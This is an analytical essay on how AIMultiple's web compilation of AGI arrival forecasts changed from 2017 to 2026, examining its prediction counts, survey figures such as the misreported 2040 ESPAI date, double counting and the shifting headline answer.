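# How AIMultiple's compilation of AGI forecasts changed from 2017 to 2026

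## The article and its surviving versions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks. Since at least 2009, AI researchers have answered surveys about when it will arrive, and company heads, forecasting sites and prediction markets have since published their own dates. Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple, has collected such dates in a single web article since mid-2017, and he rewrites it as new ones appear. The article's title mentioned 1,700 expert opinions in 2024 and 10,000 predictions by November 2026. Over the same period, its short answer on when AGI will arrive changed from "before the end of the century" to around 2030.

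AIMultiple writes for businesses that buy and use technology, and the article also advertises AIMultiple's services. *AGI/Singularity*, by Dilmegani and Sıla Ermut, is dated 9 November 2026 in its current version. A box partway down offers to automate one of the reader's business processes with AI agents for free, and the detailed data behind the charts is for premium members. Dilmegani trained as a computer engineer and has an MBA from Columbia Business School. He spent more than a decade advising companies on technology at McKinsey & Company and Altman Solon, and led commercial growth at the technology company Hypatos. Ermut is an industry analyst and former recruiter with a master's degree in social psychology. Her biography listed her field as email marketing and sales videos in May 2025, and as AI models, infrastructure, governance and business applications by November 2026.

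Neither biography mentions work in forecasting or survey research. The article doesn't strictly require it, because Dilmegani and Ermut don't run a survey. They collect other people's surveys, public statements by well-known individuals and figures from forecasting sites, and summarize them for readers in a hurry. The oldest readable version is AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, from April 2024. Its summary opens with a line for "those who came to get quick answers". The surveys come next, then the individuals, then the arguments for and against AGI, and the article has kept roughly that order.

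### What the forecasters were forecasting

Dilmegani now uses the definition of AGI given above, under which a system that fell short of people at even one kind of mental task would not qualify. AGI differs from the "singularity", which normally means a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which machines that can improve themselves produce better successors at a growing pace. AGI might set off such a rise at once, years later or never.

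AIMultiple has long conflated AGI and the singularity. In April 2024 it described the singularity as "also called" AGI and defined it as a system that combines human-level thinking with near-perfect memory. A reader had asked in the comments that January whether the article was calling the realisation of AGI the singularity, but nobody replied. By November 2026 the article defined the singularity as an event that brings a rapid increase in machine intelligence, which is closer to normal usage, but it kept the words "also called". Conflating the terms loses information in the entry for the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2 May 2025) reported that Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, while the list of predictions in the November 2026 text gives only 2045 for him.

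Several of the surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than either of these. The best-known definition comes from the research group AI Impacts. In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish at leading AI venues, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Other researchers have used the term for a less demanding milestone. In the survey behind *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), HLMI meant a computer able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition doesn't cover every task or require machines to be cheaper than workers, and it only asks for typical human performance, so one would expect earlier dates for it than for the AI Impacts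 definition, even from the same people.

Dilmegani's summaries tend to omit these differences. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and then asked by what year each would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist". Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". Dilmegani's November 2026 text describes this survey but replaces their question with "When is AGI likely to happen?"

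The second of those three answers is a 50% year, the year by which a forecaster or a group gives an event an even chance of having happened. The other half of the probability covers the event happening later or never, though readers can easily mistake the 50% year for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. In April 2024, AIMultiple presented these chances as shares of participants, writing that 10% thought AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. But the survey asked each respondent for all three years, and someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2022 did not necessarily think it likely by then. In the May 2025 text, the percentages are chances again.

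The choice of average also matters. The median 50% year in that survey was 2040, but the mean was 2081, since a few people who name very distant years can raise the mean much more than the median.

A community forecast is a date or probability pooled from the users of a forecasting site or prediction market. On Metaculus, users submit their own probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold and Kalshi, users trade, and the market price serves as the probability. Dilmegani calls all three prediction markets, which is a loose but harmless description of Metaculus. More importantly, a community forecast keeps changing, while a survey result, such as ESPAI's from 2022, stays fixed. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) notes that Metaculus users continuously adjust their estimates for the arrival of general AI. A date quoted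 from Metaculus therefore means little unless the day it was read is also given.

### Four texts and a long gap

The page gives the article's original date only in a reply to a reader's comment. In September 2023 Harper Ford asked when the article had first come out, to compare its predictions with reality. Bardia Eshghi answered for AIMultiple that it dated from mid-2017 and had "undergone constant updates since then". Nothing else on the page contradicts that date. Dilmegani has been principal analyst since 2017, and the earliest comment still displayed is from May 2019.

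Four versions of the article are still available, each showing the text as it stood on a given date. The first version's date is when the copy was stored, so AIMultiple may have written the text somewhat earlier.

| Date | Title | Number of surveys |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (stored copy) | When will singularity happen? 1700 expert opinions of AGI | 5 |
| 2 May 2025 | When Will AGI/Singularity Happen? 8,590 Predictions Analyzed | 15, 10 or 5, depending on the passage |
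| 26 February 2026 | AGI/Singularity: 9,800 Predictions Analyzed | 8 |
| 9 November 2026 | AGI/Singularity: 10,000 Predictions Analyzed | 11 (10 papers in the methodology note) |

The survey counts in the last column are inconsistent. In May 2025 Dilmegani cited "five major AI surveys" in the introduction, 15 as the basis for the timeline chart, and 10 at the start of the survey results. Nine surveys have an entry in that section. One of the nine, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did not ask for a date, and a tenth entry covers a Microsoft report on the GPT-4 model, which is not a survey. By February 2026 the figure had dropped to 8. Dilmegani does not explain the drop, but he may have started counting only peer-reviewed papers with a timeline, since that month's method note uses those terms. In November 2026 the main text had 11 surveys, and again nine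 had their own entries.

No full text from 2017 to 2023 has turned up, but dated reader comments give some evidence of what the article said. In January 2021 a reader called Vyn was rude about people who expect AGI in 2060, and Dilmegani replied that he would be happy to live that long, so the page very probably carried a 2060 date by then. The same reader posted a long argument about machine consciousness in March 2022 and again in April 2025, but it reveals little about the article. A more useful comment, from April 2021, disputes the statement that human intelligence is fixed, which is still one of Dilmegani's main reasons for thinking AGI inevitable.

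The February 2026 version survives only outside AIMultiple's site. Longterm Wiki's *AGI/Singularity Timing* has a cached copy of the article's opening, with the byline, the short answers and an account of how Dilmegani drew the chart. The wiki's editors caution that the method aggregates "heterogeneous sources with varying rigor".

At least one more version existed in between. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* cites Dilmegani's analysis of about 8,600 predictions, updated on 18 February. The year must be 2025, because the total was still 1,700 in April 2024 and had reached 9,800 by February 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* has the same rounded total in its title. The article's largest single expansion, from 1,700 to about 8,600, therefore took place in the ten months after April 2024, and no version from those months is available to show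 how Dilmegani did it.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a 2025 work by Dilmegani and Ermut titled "AGI timelines: Surveying AI researchers in 2025" and count it among surveys conducted that September. The web address they give matches none of the four versions. The citation could refer to a lost version or a separate AIMultiple page. It could also be garbled, since two other links in the same bibliography carry the tag that ChatGPT attaches to links it supplies, and chatbots sometimes invent titles. Without a copy of the text, the citation is not evidence of anything AIMultiple published.

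### How the text gets updated

Each new version replaces the old one at essentially the same address, with a new "updated on" date at the top. The citation AIMultiple suggests in November 2026 gives 2026 as the year of publication, although parts of the text are much older.

The article now has a changelog, which gives a total of 32 updates but displays only six, all undated. In five of these, Dilmegani records that he added a methodology section before the conclusion, rewrote the introduction to the timeline, replaced the number of experts and papers, updated the number of predictions, and added forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the sixth, he removed the section called "Artificial General Intelligence timeline", but a section with that name is near the top of the November 2026 page, so he must have put it back. The methodology entry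 dates from between February and November 2026, because the notes on method were beside the chart in February and just before the conclusion in November. The changelog is otherwise of limited use for reconstructing the article, because it names the parts that changed without giving the old or new figures.

Some corrections came from readers. The list of individual predictions has long included Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997, with the date 2040. In November 2021 a reader called Isaac checked the source and found that Winston had been joking. Winston had said that for 50 years people had been predicting that human-level intelligence was 20 years away, and that he was fine with that because it would eventually be true. If pressed for a number "with a knife at my throat", he would say 20 years. Dilmegani replied within hours, "We should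 have read the source more carefully," and added that he had tried to explain Winston's point better in the article.

He kept the date. In April 2024 the article still listed Winston's forecast as 2040, with a remark that the date is very hard to estimate, and the entry was there in May 2025 and November 2026. Winston meant the date as a joke about the worthlessness of 20-year forecasts, but it has been listed as a forecast for at least five years. The latest wording, that 2040 is "a date that would occur" but is tough to estimate, is further from what Winston meant than the previous wording.

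AIMultiple also corrected other errors. Until at least May 2025, the article dated the Church-Turing thesis, a founding idea about what machines can compute, to 1950. The November 2026 version gives the correct year, 1936. However, that version still contains plenty of old material. It mentions GPT-5.6 but also refers to "today's state-of-the-art models like GPT-4", a phrase left over from the year before.

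The update to a sentence on the length of tasks that AI can handle is stranger, because only the model names changed. The sentence accompanies a chart based on work by METR, a group that tests AI agents. METR times how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In May 2025 Dilmegani wrote that this length was doubling roughly every seven months, and that newer models, "like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1", could complete tasks that would take a human nearly an hour. In the November 2026 version, the newer models are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but the doubling time is still seven months and the tasks still take a human nearly an hour.

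These statements can't all be true. The two versions are eighteen months apart, and doubling every seven months would make the length of task that models can manage about six times greater over that period (2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9). If Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks of nearly an hour, then on Dilmegani's own trend the models of late 2026 should manage tasks of between five and six hours. The one-hour figure fits the models of early 2025 but is far too low for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A reader who believed both versions would conclude that AI agents had made no progress in a year and a half, which is hard to reconcile with the page's forecast of AGI within a few years.

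## What the article counts as a prediction

Dilmegani doesn't explain how he arrives at the number in the title, but each version contains enough figures on surveys, forecasting sites and individuals to reconstruct the total. The sums in this table are reconstructions, and they come close to the numbers in the titles.

| Version | Survey participants | Forecasting sites and markets | Individuals | Reconstructed sum | Advertised total |
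|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1,693 | none | none | 1,693 | 1,700 |
| May 2025 | 5,288 | 3,290 | 12 | 8,590 | 8,590 |
| February 2026 | 4,932 | about 4,867 | 15 | about 9,814 | 9,800 |
| November 2026 | over 6,000 | 3,900 | 18 | over 9,918 | 10,000 |

In April 2024, AIMultiple described the 1,700 people it counted as survey participants. The five surveys had 738, 550, 352, 32 and 21 participants, or 1,693 in all. Kurzweil, Winston and two other individuals also had entries, but the count probably didn't include them.

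By May 2025 Dilmegani was also counting individuals and Metaculus users. The Metaculus figure adds together the participant counts for four questions (1,563 + 1,474 + 172 + 81 = 3,290). Adding 12 individuals and 5,288 survey participants gives a total of exactly 8,590.

The total of 5,288 participants does not match the nine surveys with entries in the May version. Those surveys had 5,407 participants, or 4,932 without the 475 from the panel survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), so it is unclear whether the total includes the 475. The AAAI survey asked for no date, although Dilmegani presented it as one of the surveys that estimated one. Live Science reported the same total from the update of 18 February 2025, at least ten weeks before the May version, so Dilmegani may have edited the list of surveys without redoing the sum.

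He seems to have redone the total by February 2026. That month's total works out as 4,932 survey participants, about 1,100 prediction market participants, 8 members of the forecasting team Samotsvety, 3,759 Metaculus entries and 15 individuals. The copy on Longterm Wiki refers to eight surveys, which is the number left when the AAAI panel is excluded. The November text lists the panel further down the page, among "other comments and developments".

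For November 2026, Dilmegani gives three rounded figures that add up to a little over 9,900, but none of them matches the details on the same page. The surveys with entries had 5,790 participants, if the one whose size he no longer gives still counts for 32. He calls them all AI researchers and experts, but 601 are members of the public. The two surveys that he counts but doesn't describe could account for the missing 210 or more participants. Or he may have left the AAAI panel in the sum after moving its entry, which would give 6,265. The methodology note mentions ten papers instead of 11 surveys, perhaps because one of the surveys is a recurring panel, not a paper.

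Dilmegani's figure of 3,900 predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus is too low. The three current Metaculus questions alone have about 3,880 participants, Manifold has over 1,100 more, and an older Metaculus question has 81. If he had counted Manifold as he did in February, the title would give a figure of about 11,000 predictions. He also counts 18 individuals but lists 14.

### New opinions and late additions

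All five surveys in the April 2024 copy of the article predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The most recent ran from June to August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts published the results of its next survey in January 2024, so the April copy could have included them. But the sources in that copy have retrieval dates no later than 1 January 2024, so the text is probably a few months older than the copy.

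By May 2025 the article had three more surveys with a timeline. The 2023 ESPAI had 2,778 participants, who all answered in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The other two surveys were older. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, and Ross Gruetzemacher surveyed 165 experts in 2018. So about 86% of the 3,239 participants gave their views after ChatGPT's release, and 14% gave them years before it. A reader who compared the two versions of the article could easily mistake all of these views for new ones.

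Metaculus accounts for nearly half of the increase between April 2024 and May 2025, and its entries are harder to date. Dilmegani assigns two of its questions to 2020 and two to 2022, which are probably the years they opened. The question about "weakly general" AI, which he assigns to 2020, had 1,563 participants in the May 2025 text and 1,800 in August 2026, so the figure looks like a running total. Some participants must have made their forecasts before ChatGPT and some after, but the article doesn't separate them.

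In 2024 the list of individuals consisted of Kurzweil, Winston, the entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. By May 2025 Dilmegani had added eight people, who make almost no difference to the total of 8,590. Six are company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the other two are the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra. Most of the new statements date from 2023 or later.

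Between May 2025 and February 2026, Dilmegani added the prediction markets and Samotsvety and removed the AAAI panel. By November he had added the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks the same kinds of people about AI progress. He uses its eighth wave, which surveyed 205 experts, 52 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and the 601 members of the public in April and May 2026. These opinions are all recent, but the LEAP date in the article is the experts' median, so the other 653 people add to the number of predictions without affecting the date.

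### Invitations, participants and answers

Dilmegani gives the number of people invited to one survey, the number who took part in others, and the number who gave usable forecasts in Zhang's. The table compares his figures with the number of people whose answers produced each survey's date.

| Survey | Number in the article | What it counts | People behind the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 550 | invitations | 170 |
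| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | participants | 259 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | participants with usable forecasts | 289 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | participants | 461 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | participants | 1,714 |
| LEAP, wave 8, 2026 | 858 | experts, superforecasters and public | at most 205 |

The mistake about the Müller and Bostrom survey is understandable, because *Future progress in artificial intelligence* mentions "a total of ca. 550 participants". But its table of response rates shows that Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people and got 170 responses. If Dilmegani counted the 2023 ESPAI in the same way, that survey alone would contribute 20,066 predictions, the number of addresses AI Impacts wrote to.

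Readers who mistake the 550 invitations for responses also won't know that some groups replied at much higher rates than others. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups, and the response rate ranged from 10% in a Greek professional association to 65% among people at two AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The conference-goers made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of the responses, and their median 50% year was the earliest of the four groups.

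The gap in the ESPAI surveys has a different cause. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain that they gave most questions to random subsets of participants to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI and 774 answered one on the automation of all occupations. Because the questions were assigned at random, the 1,714 should be fairly typical of all 2,778 participants. Having fewer answers doesn't make the forecast date worse, but the other 1,064 people didn't make a prediction about HLMI.

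Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted respondents more strictly in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 researchers and received 524 responses, then removed 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions and 14 whose answers made no sense, which left 296. Under the rule Dilmegani applies to the ESPAI surveys, the count would be 524.

Replacing 550, 738 and 2,778 with 170, 461 and 1,714 reduces the 4,932 survey participants to 3,211. The same correction for the 2016 survey would reduce them to 3,118. This total is less exact because Grace and colleagues give 259 as the number of responses before cleaning. (Dilmegani says that this survey took place in May 2017, but the researchers collected the answers in May and June 2016.) Even some of the remaining participants gave no date. In the 2019 survey of 32 experts, 21%, or about seven people, predicted that the singularity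 would never occur, which cannot be plotted on a chart of years.

Not everyone in the ESPAI surveys named a year, either. Grace and colleagues asked roughly half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves of all 1,714 people, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the single forecast date.

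A count of 10,000 would be far too low if predictions were defined broadly enough. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and got around 250 estimates per task, or nearly 10,000 predictions about AI in one survey, though not about AGI.

Forecasting sites raise a similar problem. A trader on Manifold or Kalshi may only think that the current price is wrong. Kalshi's figure in the November text, a 45% chance of AGI by 2030, applies only to OpenAI. The Metaculus question with 81 participants was about when top forecasters would expect AGI, so the participants were predicting other people's predictions.

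### Counting the same person more than once

Someone who answers three questions on Metaculus counts three times. The two largest questions in the November text, on "weakly general" and "general" AI, have 1,800 and 1,900 participants, and many people probably answered both. Between 1,900 and 3,880 different people could have answered the three current questions. For the four questions in the May 2025 text, the range is 1,563 to 3,290. Counting each answer is reasonable if the unit is a prediction, since the questions differ. But Live Science described the total as thousands of expert opinions from scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs, although 38% of it came from Metaculus, which is open to anyone.

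A few people belonged to more than one of the four groups. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire but counted the response once for each group, so the number of individuals was somewhat below 170.

Dilmegani uses only the 296 new respondents from Zhang's survey, so this is not another case of double counting. Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. They kept this group separate from the new respondents.

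Some overlap between the surveys is still likely. The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys all went to researchers who had recently published at two big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey included both. A productive researcher could have answered several. Repeated answers from one person help show whether people change their minds, as in Zhang's group of 49, but adding them to a total makes the number of people surveyed look larger than it is.

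### What a larger count can show

Below the article, Dilmegani offers a free download with "results and timestamps of 274 data points". These cover all the article's charts and tables, so some may not concern AGI dates. Even if they all did, the article would advertise about 36 predictions for every data point. The numbers differ because most of the sources had already pooled their answers, so AIMultiple didn't analyse 10,000 separate ones, although the title might suggest that it did.

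There is a fair case for the broad count, because it shows the range of sources. The 2024 total came entirely from surveys, many of whose participants had published at the same two conferences. The 2026 total also includes forecasters, traders and company heads. These groups are likely to make different mistakes. A large total also shows a business reader that the article isn't just the opinion of a few enthusiastic executives. Larger surveys also give a better picture of what researchers think. Grace and colleagues had about four times as many participants in 2023 as in 2022, and could estimate the average view more precisely.

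But they are careful to add that this greater precision comes from the size of the sample, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. Suppose that each forecast misses the true date by a shared error b, which everyone makes, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

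More forecasts reduce only the second term and leave the shared error unchanged. Going from 1,700 to 10,000 forecasts would cut the typical error from the second term by a factor of about 2.4 (√(10,000/1,700)). This estimate is generous because it treats every entry as an independent answer to the same question.

The error that respondents share, which surveying more people would not reduce, is probably large. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents were randomly assigned to one of two forms of the same question about the same event. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% year twice as far away as those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate in other fields, but they take these framing effects as evidence against relying on the average here. Müller and Bostrom likewise warned that predictions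 about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when they are made.

The number of participants also has little influence on Dilmegani's own chart. He plots a weighted average for each year and type of source, but doesn't say what the weights are. Only 2019 has entries from more than one survey, so in every other survey year a single survey determines the point, whatever its size. Gruetzemacher's 165 experts count for as much in 2018 as the 2,778 ESPAI participants do in 2023. Weights could matter more for the forecasting sites, which have several figures in the same year. But if one weights the August 2026 dates from Metaculus and Manifold by participants, leaving out Manifold's 1,100 traders changes the average by less than a year.

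## How the headline answer moved to earlier dates

The headline answer is the short reply at the top of the article to the question of when AGI will happen. It differs in each of the four versions, and Dilmegani gives no method for it. The table lists the answers beside the dates he gives for surveys further down in the article.

| Version | Headline answer | Survey dates in the body |
|---|---|---|
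| April 2024 | Before the end of the century | A majority before 2060 |
| May 2025 | Researchers around 2040, formerly around 2060; entrepreneurs around 2030 | 2040–2061 |
| February 2026 | Researchers in the 2040s; community forecasts around the 2030s; entrepreneurs in a few years | Not in the surviving extract |
| November 2026 | Between the late 2020s and early 2030s | 2047–2061 |

Much of the apparent shift in the middle column, about 70 years closer in two and a half years, comes from a change in the kind of answer. "Before the end of the century" is an outer limit, while "around 2040" is a central estimate, and one person could believe both. The newest survey in the April 2024 text was the 2022 ESPAI, in which researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2059. If AIMultiple had put that date at the top, the answer in 2024 would have been "around 2060", and the move to 2040 a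 year later would have looked like 20 years instead of 60.

In 2024, AIMultiple wrote that the consensus in the 2010s had been that AGI was around 50 years away, but that some leading researchers had since changed their views. It said Hinton believed in 2023 that AGI could take 5 to 20 years. Hinton was less certain in the X post that Dilmegani now cites, where he predicts 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence" and adds that nobody really knows. The article's wording has still become firmer, changing from "believed" in the 2024 and 2025 versions to "found" in the November 2026 version.

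The 50-year consensus was also more recent than it sounds. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list with entries up to 2023, has median 50% years between 2035 and 2050 for the surveys of 2009 to 2013. Among researchers, dates of about 2060 or later appear only in the surveys from 2016 to 2022. So "formerly around 2060" is a fair description of the years just before ChatGPT, but the earlier surveys had already produced dates close to 2040. (Many of their participants came from AGI conferences, and AI Impacts expects such people to lean towards optimism.)

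### The researchers' own date drops out

In February 2026 the headline answer still had separate dates for three groups, including researchers, as the copy on Longterm Wiki shows. By November Dilmegani had replaced them with a single range, "between late 2020s and early 2030s", and a remark that the timeline had shortened after ChatGPT's launch.

Meanwhile, the start of the survey range moved later. In May 2025, Dilmegani wrote that most surveys indicated a 50% probability of AGI between 2040 and 2061. In November 2026, the range was 2047 to 2061. The start changed because a figure was corrected, not because opinion changed. The range also mixes surveys taken up to 17 years apart, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. Even so, none of the survey dates falls in the headline's window. The earliest, 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, is before the new range but still several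 years after the early 2030s.

The forecasts from online communities and company leaders do fit. In August 2026, Metaculus users expected "weakly general" AI in 2028, a machine that could pass a long adversarial Turing test in 2029, and "general" AI in 2033. Manifold's traders gave a slightly later date, 2034. Of the 14 individuals on the list, seven name dates between 2027 and 2030, and all seven are or were company heads, founders or investors. Two more, Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, name 2026. Cotra, Winston, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber name later dates, and Hinton gives a range from 2028 to 2043.

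The article already included similar dates in May 2025. Its conclusion said that recent forecasts, "especially from entrepreneurs", suggested AGI could emerge as early as 2026–2035, and the November 2026 conclusion keeps that sentence. The article now also presents this early possibility, with slightly different years, as the answer at the top of the page.

There are good reasons to prefer these sources. The researchers in the latest ESPAI answered in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Community forecasts and public statements can be updated as it changes. In January 2026 Hassabis gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. The heads of AI companies also see new models before outsiders do. Grace and colleagues write that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may lack general forecasting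 skills.

But if new information and forecasting skill were decisive, the forecasts on Dilmegani's own page would support a later date. The experts on the LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026, and their median year was 2050 for a 50% chance and 2039 for a 25% chance. Even 2039 is after the headline's window. The panel was asked when half its members would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after AGI itself, but the delay would have to be about 17 years to reconcile 2050 with 2033. Of the forecasters on the page, the Samotsvety team has the best-documented record, and its members have done well in tournaments that score probabilities against outcomes. In January 2026, eight of them put the 50% year at 2041.

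In both 2025 and 2026, Dilmegani wrote that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers, adding, "This is expected as they benefit from increased interest in AI." He was blunter in a press story, where he cautioned that such optimism "fuels investment" and that the two chief executives in question ran loss-making companies dependent on investor confidence. Shimabukuro (2025) quotes the story in an article written with help from ChatGPT. A year later, Dilmegani's headline matched the dates of the entrepreneurs he had warned about. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a similar gap in a study of experts, most of whom did not expect AI to reach superintelligence by the end of the decade.

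A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and most Metaculus users presumably have no AI company to finance. Their agreement with the company leaders is the best argument for the November headline, but it is weaker than it looks because the forecasts are for different milestones. Two of the three Metaculus dates are for "weakly general" AI and a Turing test, and Altman's is for a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Only the Metaculus question on "general" AI comes close to Dilmegani's definition of AGI, and its date, 2033, is at the far end of the window.

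The narrow window may also mislead readers about how certain the forecasters are, because it covers only the central dates of several sources and leaves out the uncertainty within each. Samotsvety's forecast runs from a 10% chance in 2026 to a 90% chance by 2164, and LEAP's middle half runs from 2039 to 2065. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* argues against reporting only the median year. For readers who need a very simple answer, it suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The February 2026 answer was vaguer than November's but a better summary, because it included the disagreement between the groups.

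### How 2047 became 2040

The May 2025 headline was based largely on a mistake. Dilmegani wrote that "current surveys" of researchers predicted AGI around 2040, but the 2023 ESPAI was the only survey in that text from after ChatGPT's release that asked for a date. His entry for it reads "high-level machine intelligence is estimated to occur until 2040", but Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the page Dilmegani now cites for the result, also gives 2047, and 2040 does not appear in its text.

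With the correct figure, the headline would have shown researchers' forecast moving from about 2060 to 2047, a shift of 13 years instead of 20. The entry also left out the probability, although the one below it, for the 2022 survey, correctly refers to a 50% chance. Dilmegani used "until" to mean "by" throughout that version, but without the 50% it reads like a deadline.

Live Science took it that way, reporting in its account of the February 2025 update that the survey of 2,778 scientists "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". This turned an even chance by 2047 into a near-certainty by 2040. In the summary under the headline, Live Science went further and said scientists in general expected AGI before 2040, "slashing 20 years off previous predictions".

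Live Science also reported the survey range, which should have raised doubts, because scientists who generally expected AGI before 2040 would be unlikely to give 50% dates between 2040 and 2061. It described the range as a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive between those years, based on an averaging of the data. Dilmegani's sentence can be read that way, but the surveys don't support that reading. Most of the surveys' 50% dates fall within the range, and some of the probability falls well before 2040. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

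ZME Science repeated the wrong year but not the deadline, reporting that the 2,778 researchers estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. It added that many researchers had believed AGI was a century away "just a decade ago", which would make the shift much larger still. Some may have believed that, but the survey medians from around that time were about 30 to 45 years away.

The October 2025 press story that Shimabukuro quotes is closer to the surveys. It reports that most experts think the singularity is "probably about 20 years away", or around 2045. The journalist may have rounded the figure, or Dilmegani may have corrected it by then.

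The date of the correction is unclear. The "2040s" in the February 2026 headline could refer to either 2040 or 2047, and the extract on Longterm Wiki stops before the survey's entry. In November 2026 Dilmegani gives the correct year, 2047, and the 50% probability. None of the six changelog entries displayed mentions the change, so a reader who had seen 2040 in the press would not learn from the page that it was wrong. The old date also still appears further down, in a passage on probabilistic forecasting that was not in the May 2025 text, which says that "a 50% probability by 2040 reflects consensus under uncertainty". No recent survey on the page has that result.

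The source of the 2040 date is uncertain. It is the median 50% year in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so Dilmegani may have copied it into the wrong entry. It could also come from the 2023 ESPAI itself, where respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% year 17 years away, in 2040. Someone may have mistakenly used that figure instead of the combined one, but nothing on the page confirms this.

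The 2040 at the bottom of the old survey range could have come from either of the same two sources, the misreported ESPAI figure or the actual median from Müller and Bostrom. The ESPAI figure is more likely, because when Dilmegani corrected that entry to 2047, the range changed to 2047 too, although his entry for Müller and Bostrom still has AGI probably emerging between 2040 and 2050.

### "In all cases" and "inevitable"

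Two other claims in the article are about agreement among experts. In April 2024, AIMultiple wrote of its five surveys that "in all cases, the majority of participants" expected the singularity before 2060. The 2019 survey of 32 experts, described a few paragraphs later on the same page, is a counterexample, since 45% predicted a date before 2060, 34% a later date and 21% that the singularity would never occur.

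The claim would be true of that survey if one counted only the people who named a date (45 of 79, or 57%). But AIMultiple wrote "participants", which should include those who doubt that the event will ever happen. The two ESPAI surveys don't clearly support the claim either. Their dates come from averaged probability curves, which reached 50% in 2059 and 2060 according to the April text. An average curve that reaches 50% in 2059 doesn't show how many participants expected HLMI before 2060, and one that reaches it in 2060 isn't evidence that a majority expected an earlier date. By May 2025 Dilmegani had replaced the sentence with the survey range, prefaced by "while predictions vary".

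Emerj, a firm that publishes research on AI in business, ran the 2019 survey. Its *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports that 21% of respondents believe the singularity is "unlikely to ever occur", which AIMultiple changed to the stronger "never". The percentages fit 29 answers, not 32, so the 21% would be six people instead of seven. They were still the second-largest group, after those who chose 2036 to 2060.

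AIMultiple probably also took the figure of 550 participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the reworded question, from Emerj's article, which introduces the two philosophers in nearly the same terms. Emerj warns that it has paraphrased the questions, but AIMultiple seems to have copied the paraphrase without the warning.

The answer to whether AGI would ever happen grew stronger with time. In April 2024 the quick answer was "According to most AI experts, yes", and a heading further down described AGI as seeming inevitable to most experts. By May 2025 Dilmegani had moved "inevitable" to the top: "According to most AI experts, AGI is inevitable." He kept that wording in 2026. Live Science reported the claim as "a matter of when, not if".

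The older answer has decent support. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports that 90% of experts in recent studies thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within 100 years. But people can think an event plausible, or even very likely, without thinking it inevitable, and we can't tell which they believe from their answers to a question about dates.

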